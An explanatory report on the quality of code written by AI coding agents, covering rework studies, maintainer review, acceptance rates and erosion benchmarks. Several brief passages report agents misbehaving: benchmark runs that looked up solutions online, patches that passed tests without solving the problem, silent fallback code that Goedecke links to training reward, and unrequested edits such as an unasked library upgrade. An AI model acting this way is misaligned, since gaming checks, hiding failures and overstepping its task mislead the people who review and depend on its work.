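Xia and Miller's result depends more on how they sorted the changes. They mainly applied keyword rules to programmers' descriptions, and used a language model for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues reran this design on their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on the sorting method. Keyword rules agreed with human labels much less than language models did. One rule searched for "auth" to find security work, but also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This made agents' code seem to need far more preventive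 work than it did.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing the fixes with the original changes. They also found more repairs, so agents' code from 2025 probably did need somewhat more fixing than human code in the same projects. The 49% estimate of how much more is much less certain.

Researchers disagree about who fixes most of the code that agents write, partly because they count different things. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code opened 69.6% of the pull requests that repaired it, and humans opened 27.4%. Xia and Miller found that humans made more than half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. The 69.6% may also include some human correction, because a programmer can notice a fault and ask the agent to repair it.

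In projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, people also changed agents' lines more often relative to human lines, by about 6% for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share. This is only weak evidence that review prevents rework, because the estimate's interval barely excludes zero, and together the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explain only 6% of the differences between projects.

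### Duplicated code

Duplicates like the shop's second rounding function can survive for years, so a study of deletions will miss them. GitClear counts them directly, and its *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports that copied code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025. Moved code, often a sign that a programmer has put something where other parts of the project can reuse it, fell from 25% to less than 10%.

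A newer GitClear report, written with the toolmaker GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives its main results:

- Duplication was 81% above its level before AI.
- Moved code was down 70%.
- Changes to code more than a year old had fallen by 74% since 2023.
- Code that hides errors without dealing with their cause was up 47%.

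Some of these trends may be slowing. Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication had not grown as much as before and that churn had risen "only somewhat".

GitClear found a far larger increase in duplication than the uncertain 7% the Carnegie Mellon team found in projects that adopted Cursor, but both could be right. GitClear tracked many projects over time without a control group, so its increase may include changes unrelated to AI. The Carnegie Mellon team had a control group, but developers in that group could have been using Copilot or ChatGPT. If those tools also increased duplication, the comparison would understate AI's effect.

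GitClear's measure probably misses some duplicates too, because it counts only repeated blocks of at least five consecutive lines. An agent that has not seen `toCents` is unlikely to reproduce it line for line, and a function that does the same job with different code would not count.

### What a deletion can mean

In the invented shop, a programmer might delete code for several reasons. An agent could build three versions of the sales dashboard for the owner to choose from, and the programmer would delete the other two. These experiments take little effort, like the vague ideas that Hashimoto had agents try without expecting to release them. The programmer might also delete the duplicate rounding function to correct a fault.

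Moving the discount rule to the pricing module would also count as a deletion, because the code disappears from one file and appears in another. This kind of revision is healthy, so a low rate of deletion can be a bad sign. The lasting rise in complexity after projects adopted Cursor, and the fall in changes to old code, suggest that some teams may be deleting too little.

The timing of a deletion gives some indication of its cause. The unused dashboards never became part of the project, so they would not appear in a survival study, but they would appear in editor logs if the programmer deleted them there. Code deleted a week after release is more likely to have been faulty than code deleted after five years, but a team may also improve good code within days because it has just learned what customers want.

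The largest published figure comes from *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), a report on 22,000 developers by Faros, a company that sells engineering data. In the report, "code churn" rises by 861% as teams go from low to high AI use. Faros defines churn as the number of lines deleted in a quarter divided by the number added. This counts deleted lines of any age, unlike GitClear's measure of the same name.

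An increase of 861% means the ratio of deleted to added lines became 9.6 times as high. A team that used to delete five lines for every 100 it added would now delete 48, and might be throwing away a lot of new work. A team that used to delete 20 would now delete 192. Its code would be shrinking, so it is more likely to be clearing out an old system.

Faros says its data could mean that programmers are replacing poor AI-written code, finally replacing old systems, or returning sooner to code they never liked. But on the report's cover, Faros states that rework is rising faster than output. Faros also compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use without a control group, so other changes over those two years could have contributed to the results.

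Rework figures should also be compared with the amount of code that lasts. In January 2026, GitClear reported that heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much durable code. Suppose a non-user writes 110 lines and soon reworks ten, or 9%. A heavy user would rework 90 lines. If they also produced 400 lasting lines, their rework rate would be 18%, twice the non-user's. If they produced 1,000, it would be 8%, slightly lower than the non-user's. GitClear adds that part of the difference in output comes from which developers use AI most, rather than from the AI itself.

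A team can learn more from its own history than from any of these averages. Faros recommends checking every month, for each project, when the deleted lines were written. The team would still have to read a sample of the changes to find out why people made them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this and found that most of the apparent fixes in their data had nothing to do with repairing the earlier change.

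## What reviewers change or reject

Counts of reworked code track changes only after a project accepts them, so they leave out the many changes that reviewers sent back or rejected, including some that passed every test.

### Why working code can be unfit to merge

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task in a C++ program. The agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it everywhere the program printed a warning. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error output.

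The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning. Under the benchmark, this is a reason to reject the change.

Tests mostly check what a program does now, while a reviewer also has to consider how hard the code will be to change later. Reviewers may want tests and documentation for the new code, and a diff small enough to read. An agent's change can fall short on all of these without breaking anything.

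### Patches that passed the tests

METR has twice compared test results with human judgments of patches (sets of code changes) written by AI agents. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two of the large open-source projects used in its first speed trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers read 15 of its patches closely and judged that none could be merged as written, including the four that had passed the tests.

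| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing patches acceptable. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent left roughly a third of the work. METR calls these estimates very rough, and its researchers did not maintain either project.

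One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human version was short and called a helper function to count the characters. The agent wrote a new function to find every boundary between characters and counted from those. It also added three input checks that the human version lacked.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts. METR chose 95 of the 500 real issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, from three of its projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches.

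The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without being told who wrote each patch. They would have merged only 68% of these human patches. Maintainers evidently differ in taste, or their standards change, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be between about 54% and 80%. The model that scored 34% before the adjustment would score 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

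METR made the review easier for the agents by deleting their leftover debugging files and asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the four passing patches of 2025. But the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. METR counted a patch as a failure even if a maintainer sent it back for a ten-minute edit. It therefore doesn't claim that agents are unable to write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

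The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 often produced patches with only quality problems where earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Claude models.

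### Newer models

The newest model METR tested came out in September 2025, before the releases that Willison and others credit with making agents reliable. The best evidence on later models comes from FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes the `LOG_WARNING` task. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, also sells the coding agent Devin.

More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 original tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed blockers (faults that would stop them from merging a patch) and less serious criteria such as readability. A patch scores zero if it has any blocker, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the points.

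In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on version 1.1, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). This is probably a real improvement, but its size is uncertain because the benchmark changed in between. For example, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up a solution online (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

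On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores don't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of the patches, because a patch with no blockers can still lose points. A model would score 45.5% if 35% of its patches had blockers and scored zero, and the other 65% earned 70% of the points each. Since no patch can earn more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have had no blockers.

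Cognition also gives no score for human programmers. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches they saw, so 100% may not be a realistic standard. Still, the scores leave plenty of room for improvement, and Cognition reports from its work on Devin that models have trouble with unstated intentions and constraints.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Real pull requests can be unfinished or attempt tasks nobody wanted done, unlike the patches in benchmarks. The main source for research on them is now AIDev, the collection that Rahman and colleagues used to study how long code survives. It mostly covers agents from before the autumn of 2025.

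Acceptance rates vary a lot by task. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), projects accepted 84.0% of agents' routine maintenance changes, 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of attempts to make a program faster. Agents may be better at well-structured work, but reviewers may also be less strict about documentation. Programmers in Huang and colleagues' survey preferred to delegate similar tasks.

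Acceptance rates for individual agents are much harder to interpret because they differ between studies. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports that projects accepted 68.0% of Copilot's pull requests and 77.9% of Codex's. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex again had the highest rate, but Copilot averaged 45%, compared with 67% for Cursor and 66% for Claude.

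Whether a study counts open pull requests could produce a gap like the one between Copilot's two figures. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests, and projects merge 45, close 21 without merging and leave 34 open. The acceptance rate is 45% if all 100 are counted, but 68% if only the 66 merged or closed ones are. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), for instance, leaves out open pull requests and counts those closed without merging as rejected.

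Some programmers also check an agent's work before opening a pull request and discard the failures, which raises the agent's acceptance rate. A ranking by acceptance rate may therefore reflect how people use each agent more than how well it writes code.

Acceptance rates also depend on which projects and agents a study includes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 61% of 11,048 completed agent pull requests in popular projects had been merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked only at fixes and left out Codex, the agent with the highest acceptance rate. Projects had rejected 46% of the remaining 3,225 fixes.

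An earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), found that 83.8% of pull requests written with an agent were accepted. Most of these, like most human ones, were merged without revision after submission. But the programmers may have corrected the agent's work before submitting it, which the pull request would not show. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reviews this research and reports that projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same programmers wrote themselves. It also cites a wider comparison in which agents again had the lower acceptance rate.

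*Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that when researchers read rejected agent pull requests by hand, the main causes of rejection were abandonment by reviewers, duplication of other work, and failing builds or tests. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. Another study looked at rejected pull requests with review comments and found mostly functional failures.

Style faults seem less important here than in METR's study, but METR had already filtered out nearly all the patches that failed tests. Reviewers can also ask for a style fix and then accept the change, so the fault wouldn't appear in a count of rejections.

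Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) counts review comments on 22,743 AI-written pull requests, which drew 1.6 times as many findings each as human-written ones and broke 2.1 times as many of the team's own rules. Kodus presents the findings as bugs, but programmers implemented only a third of all its suggestions, so many of the findings may have been wrong or unimportant. Counting per pull request also makes AI look worse if its pull requests are longer.

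### What reduces each fault

Programmers can give an agent a project's rules in writing, or have a program check the result. Neither METR nor Cognition tested the same agents on the same tasks with and without written rules, so most of the evidence that written rules help comes from programmers' own experience.

| Fault | Written instructions | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken conventions | Hashimoto's rule file stopped nearly all the mistakes it listed; Luu's agents still broke rules occasionally | A style checker rejects whatever it has a rule for |
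| Excess code | Karpathy got shorter code by asking for it afterwards | A limit on added lines catches large excesses |
| Duplicated helpers | Naming the existing function should help, but nobody measured the effect | A search for repeated blocks misses functions that do the same job with different code |
| Weak tests | Asking for a specific kind of testing worked for Luu; asking for more tests did not | Running the new tests on the old code exposes some that prove nothing |
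| Missing documentation | METR suggests that a reminder may be enough, but did not test this | A program can confirm that documentation exists, but not easily that it is useful |
| Changes nobody requested | No measured effect | A list of permitted files blocks edits elsewhere |

Written rules are not enough on their own. Every agent in FrontierCode received the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and many patches still failed. In METR's 2025 study, the researchers spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, largely on how to test its work, but 14 of the 15 patches they read still had too few tests. The patches might have been worse without these instructions, however.

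The clearest comparison in this area is Matter's experiment, which was about a different fault. A written rule made agents less likely to write substitutes for missing packages, but most runs still produced one. A rule about style may work better, though this is a guess, because an agent can follow it and still finish the task.

Some of FrontierCode's checks would be useful in an ordinary project. In one, Lu and colleagues run the agent's new tests on the code from before the change, where the tests must fail. In the invented shop, a test that a new customer pays full price would pass before and after the agent adds the discount, so it doesn't show whether the discount works. A test that a customer with ten earlier orders pays 5% less would fail on the old code and pass on the new.

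This check doesn't show whether the tests are complete. The agent could test a customer with ten orders but not one with nine. The check also wouldn't catch a test based on a misreading of the request.

FrontierCode also checks the scope of a change. It can specify which files the agent may edit, how many lines it may add, and whether a change has to stay inside a particular function. These limits should work against unrequested changes because they catch any forbidden edit. But somebody has to know in advance which files the task needs. Limiting the shop's agent to the checkout file would have forced it to put the discount rule in the wrong place.

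Lu and colleagues have a language model compare the diff with a written criterion for qualities that are hard to define. The maintainers test each set of criteria by trying to get a bad solution accepted and by writing a good solution in an unusual way. Few teams could spend 40 hours preparing to review one task, so everyday AI review will probably be less reliable than the benchmark's grading.

Automatic checks are therefore better for any rule that a program can test exactly, such as formatting or forbidden files. Written instructions are still worth having for other rules because they take little effort. Neither would have caught the `LOG_WARNING` fault unless someone had anticipated it.

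### What review costs people

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to 45% of respondents. Half said that each developer now opened at least 25% more pull requests than before their team adopted AI, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. If a team opens 25% more pull requests and each is 20% longer, reviewers have 50% more code to read. Reviews had become slower for 38% of respondents and faster for 25%.

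In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% understood the intent of a change without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones.

This kind of review is likely to miss design faults, such as the shop's misplaced discount rule. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how much of the system it could damage.

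Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. An agent that misinterpreted a request may repeat the error when it reviews the code. Most respondents (74%) said a human always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. This gives some protection, but it doesn't reveal faults that the reviewer failed to flag.

The sponsor sells a separate AI reviewer, so it has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overloaded and that agents shouldn't check their own work. Another LeadDev report from 2026 found that only 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% a year earlier. The two surveys asked different questions, so the 47% figure is not a good estimate of how common AI review is among programmers in general.

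Other evidence broadly supports the claim about overload. Woodruff had argued that AI produces code faster than developers can read it, and in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) finds support for this in a paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which draws on work records of about 720,000 engineers at 655 firms. Faros also found longer reviews and more unreviewed merges, though Osmani points out that Faros, like CodeRabbit, sells to this market.

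AI review may not help human reviewers keep up. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI review thought it made their reviews faster and better, but they had as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't use it. This could be because busy reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The developers gave their highest ratings to measures that came before a human reviewer opened the pull request. One of their complaints was about authors who had not read their own code.

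### What open-source projects accept

This problem is worse for open-source maintainers, because strangers can send them code and many maintainers review it unpaid. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected an AI-written pull request of 13,000 lines. Nobody had time to review that much code, even though it was not necessarily bad, and the maintainers found AI-written code "more taxing" to review than human code.

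By late 2025 the code of conduct for Zig, another programming language, prohibited any use of language models for issues, pull requests and comments. One argument for such a ban is that maintainers review newcomers' work in the hope of gaining regular contributors. A maintainer may spend two hours on a poor first contribution for this reason. If its author passes every comment to an agent, the author may learn little, and the maintainer could have given the task to an agent directly.

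SQLite does not accept code from agents, but it accepts their bug reports if a maintainer can run a test to confirm the bug. It had strict rules about contributions long before agents. Its code is in the public domain, and contributors have to sign a legal statement giving up their rights to what they submit. Contributors can't sign as confidently for code from a model, because the model may have reproduced part of somebody else's program.

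Ghostty's maintainers welcome AI as a tool and use it themselves. Their policy, adopted in early 2026, requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and test the result themselves, and it allows AI-written pull requests only for issues the maintainers have already accepted. In the policy, the maintainers blame bad contributions on unqualified people rather than on the tools. Hashimoto similarly complained about plausible but wrong submissions from strangers.

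A ban is hard to enforce, since a careful contributor's AI-assisted code may look like anyone else's. It also turns away good changes. Ghostty's rules allow good changes, but maintainers still have to review them. Requiring an accepted issue should at least reduce duplicates and abandoned pull requests, two of the main reasons agents' work was rejected in the GitHub studies. Better coding models would not solve either problem, because a patch can be unwanted even if its code is perfect.

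## Design and rewriting in large projects

A change that deserves approval on its own can still make the next change harder. Agents are prone to making such changes because, in a large project, they read only the files that seem relevant and stop when the task seems done. The shortest way to finish is often to add a special case to a function that already does most of what the task requires. The next agent cannot tell that the special case was a shortcut and adds another beside it.

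### Three requests to one function

Suppose the invented shop has a function, `orderTotal`, that calculates a basket's total price in euros. Over a few weeks the owner makes three requests, and a programmer gives each one to a new agent session.

1. **Charge Swiss customers in francs.** For Swiss addresses, the agent makes `orderTotal` look up the day's exchange rate and convert the total. In case the exchange-rate service doesn't answer, it uses a rate of 1.
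2. **Email a receipt.** The receipt needs the total, so the agent calls `orderTotal` again, with a new option that also returns each item's price. The email goes out seconds after the payment, so the rate is the same.
3. **Refund returned orders.** The agent adds a refund option to `orderTotal`, which looks up the rate once more.

A customer buys mugs for €100 at a rate of 0.95 and pays 95 francs. Three weeks later, when the rate is 0.92, the customer returns them and gets 92 francs back. The tests all pass because they use a fixed exchange rate.

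Each change did what the owner asked, but nobody decided that an order should record the amount the customer paid. Adding this at the first request would have taken one more database field. After the third, the programmer has to change the payment, receipt and refund code, and get the amounts for earlier Swiss orders from the shop's bank.

### Unwanted fallbacks

The exchange rate of 1 is a fallback, which is code that runs when the intended method fails. If the exchange-rate service is down, the customer pays 100 francs for the mugs and nobody at the shop sees an error.

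Goedecke writes in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* that Claude Code, Codex and Copilot constantly write fallback code. For example, if a programmer wants to group wiki pages by topic with an established clustering method, the agent will usually add a simpler method, such as alphabetical grouping, in case the first fails. The programmer may then judge the clustering method by results that alphabetical grouping produced.

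Goedecke finds the habit of writing fallback code worst in prototypes, where people rarely read the code line by line. In a change to an existing product, a programmer can remove the fallbacks before opening a pull request. Goedecke guesses that the habit comes from training, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed and so earns the model more reward. Some programmers report that it helps to tell the model several times not to write fallback code.

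The shop might reasonably want a fallback, such as yesterday's exchange rate. But that is for the owner to decide, and the code should at least record each time it uses the fallback.

### Benchmarks that make agents extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task in code that people wrote, so the agent's own earlier decisions never make its work harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 36 programs in three to eight steps each, for a total of 196 steps. At each step, the agent is told what the program must now do, but not how to organise the code. It continues from its own earlier code, with no memory of the previous conversation. Hidden tests then check both the new behaviour and the behaviour required in earlier steps.

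In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add support for JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function has to rework those functions at the second step and again at the fifth.

Orlanski and colleagues measure structure in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises by one with each simple branch, such as the check for a Swiss address. Each function gets a weight:

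weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, if a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which weighs 120, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, which weigh 12 each, its erosion is 120 out of 240, or 50%.

Across 15 models, erosion rose over the steps in 77% of attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because it handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. The average cost of a step more than doubled.

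Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-run Python projects. Erosion averaged 34% in these projects and 68% in the agents' code, and it rose over time in 53% of the human projects. They calculate that agents' code erodes about five times as fast per step, but the steps are hard to compare because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a human step is the gap between two randomly chosen commits and could contain a one-line fix or a year of work.

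Telling the agents to avoid wasteful code made their initial code cleaner but generally didn't slow its decline in quality. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

*SlopCode Bench*, a results page from Snorkel AI, a sponsor of the benchmark, adds results for newer models. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

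| Model and effort setting | Steps passed, with all earlier tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 50% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 70% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 56% | 16% |
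| Human projects | – | 34% | 19% |

Verbosity has fallen a lot, and GPT-6 Astra's best figure is below the human average. Erosion depends more on the effort setting than on the age of the model. Opus 5.5's code was less eroded at the higher setting, but each step cost about four times as much.

GPT-6 Astra passed only three more steps than GPT-5.5, which could be chance. A program can mostly work and still have a low pass rate, because one missed edge case can fail every later step. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 passed the tests of the main described behaviour at 74% of steps.

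### Tangled code or hidden errors

Agents could fail at later stages because their code has become tangled or because it contains errors they haven't noticed. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of unnoticed errors. Ten agents tried to build 73 features from the histories of real projects, each in two to ten stages. They passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but completed only 28.5% of the features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

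Agents got a stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed, and 22.6% of the time when it had failed. After a failed stage, they never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. As long as every earlier stage had passed, agents did about as well at the fourth stage and beyond as at the second. This suggests that growing disorder was not the main problem, although the attempts that got that far probably involved easier features and better agents.

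Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two explanations more directly. They gave agents the same task twice, once in code that the project's developers had written and once in code containing the agent's own earlier changes. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. But the disadvantage disappeared when that work passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task.

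Pan and colleagues used sequences of only three changes, and the developers' version of a typical change was 17 lines long. A structural problem that takes dozens of changes to develop would not appear in such short sequences.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code can be harder for models to build on even when it passes its tests. They removed functions from real projects, had agents write them again, and kept the versions that passed the same tests as the originals. In most comparisons, older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did worse on the next task when they started from agent-written code rather than the original code, by up to 13.1 points.

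Small variations in how the code checked its input and handled errors best predicted the difference, while complexity mostly did not explain it. Unwanted fallbacks also appear in input checks and error handling. However, the tests for the next task came from projects built on the human code, so they may have favoured that code. Both studies fit Luu's remark that whatever nobody tests gets worse.

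A team can reduce erosion with little effort, but that may not improve the design much. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested a tool that measured the code after each change and named any function that had become too complex. On SlopCodeBench problems, this cut the erosion of GPT-6 Luna's code from about 70% to almost zero, but the code did not become detectably more correct.

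Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that had only one caller back into that caller, 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained on those problems for three of the four models. An agent could split `orderTotal` into six functions in the same way without giving the shop a record of what its customers paid.

### A C compiler in two weeks

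Some of the systems agents have built are much larger than benchmark tasks. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini (February 2026), describes assigning 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust, with the goal of compiling the Linux kernel. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that this took two weeks.

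The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked without Carlini's intervention. Beforehand, however, he had to design the tests, the working environment and the feedback that would keep the agents on course, according to a summary of his account, *Link* (2026). The goal was also unusually clear, because C has had a published standard for decades and existing programs provide demanding checks, including the databases SQLite and Postgres, which the new compiler can build.

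Some faults remained that Carlini could not fix. For example, the compiler cannot produce the 16-bit code that x86 processors sometimes need.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary of the review, Lattner thinks AI is automating implementation and translation, which makes design and stewardship more important. Carlini built the compiler as a stress test, so it provides little evidence of how agents would cope with years of user requests.

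### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

People use the program Bun to run JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in Zig in April 2021, so he had about five years' experience with the project when agents translated it into Rust in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

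Sumner's reason, quoted in Willison (2026), was the long list of bug fixes and the worry about crashes. Bun mixed automatically managed memory with manually managed memory. Rust's compiler checks for many of the mistakes this mix can cause.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main steps:

1. Sumner divided the work among four separate copies of the project, with 16 agents in each, and banned slow commands, including Rust's own build tool.
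2. The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Two reviews looked for faults in each commit before it went in.
3. None of the result compiled. Agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors, one part of the program at a time.

Bun's existing tests measured how closely the Rust translation matched the original, and it passed 99.8% of them within six days, Vanek reports in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*. Sumner merged it on 14 May. Willison puts the pre-merge cost at around $165,000 at list prices, or about 31 cents per line of Zig.

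The merged change added 1,009,257 lines, nearly twice the size of the Zig code, though the count may include more than the translation. One analysis found 13,000 "unsafe" blocks, which limit the benefit Sumner wanted because they allow operations that Rust's compiler cannot check for memory errors.

*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the 6,755 commits made over ten days, found 255 commits from one project already under way to remove unsafe blocks. It also found a separate branch for repairing performance tests.

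Anthropic employees ran both projects with Anthropic's models, and a company has less reason to publicise a rewrite that failed. The projects show what agents could do in 2026 with expert preparation, but not how often such attempts succeed.

### What defined behaviour explains

Both projects fit the idea that agents do well when an existing system or test suite defines the right behaviour. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides a broader test, with 69 tasks of five to 15 steps. Each step is a request with a budget of two to four hours. Agents build on their own code and must pass every step to solve a task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the nine models, passing 56.8% of the steps but solving only 18.5% of the tasks.

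| Kind of work | What the agent starts with | Solved, all nine models | Solved, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a library faster | Working but slow code | 15.0% | 34.7% |
| Moving an old application to newer tools | The working application | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Adding the features of later releases | An empty project, a skeleton or an earlier release | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Following a standard through new versions | A specification and no implementation | 2.9% | 8.8% |

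Following a standard was the hardest kind of work for agents, even though a specification defines each version in detail, often with an official test suite. This may be because in the two easier kinds, the agent has a working program that it can run and compare with its own. However, the tasks also differ in size. Following a standard can begin with a complete PHP interpreter, which took 37,000 lines in the reference solution.

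Comparisons within a task are more convincing because the work is the same. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In a successful attempt at the same migration, the agent made the same upgrade, but then compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed it.

Zeng and colleagues found this pattern more generally. Successful agents tended to check their work against something independent, while failing agents relied on their own tests.

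The evidence that agents do worse when they must choose a program's structure is weaker. Agents choose the structure in SlopCodeBench and get low scores, but they must also work out some edge cases that its descriptions leave out, which may lower their scores. Snorkel AI also lists LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9%, but Snorkel AI lists no human score for comparison. None of these studies compares agents given a good structure with agents that choose their own for the same program.

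### Whether cheap rewriting makes design matter less

Hashimoto thinks the Bun port shows that projects are no longer locked into their programming language, because Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. Willison describes a company that used agents to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps as one shared app. The company expected to be able to port back to separate apps if the rewrite turned out to be a mistake.

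On this view, a team can make an early decision quickly and reverse it later. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, also expects code to need less rescuing, because models will write cleaner code and get better at repairing existing code. SlopCodeBench supports this expectation for verbosity, but much less clearly for erosion.

Other programmers worry about the cost of maintaining all this code. James Shore, whom Willison also quotes, points out that if a team writes twice as much code and each part costs as much to maintain as before, its total maintenance cost doubles. If each part also costs twice as much to maintain, the total quadruples. The total stays the same only if the cost of maintaining each part halves.

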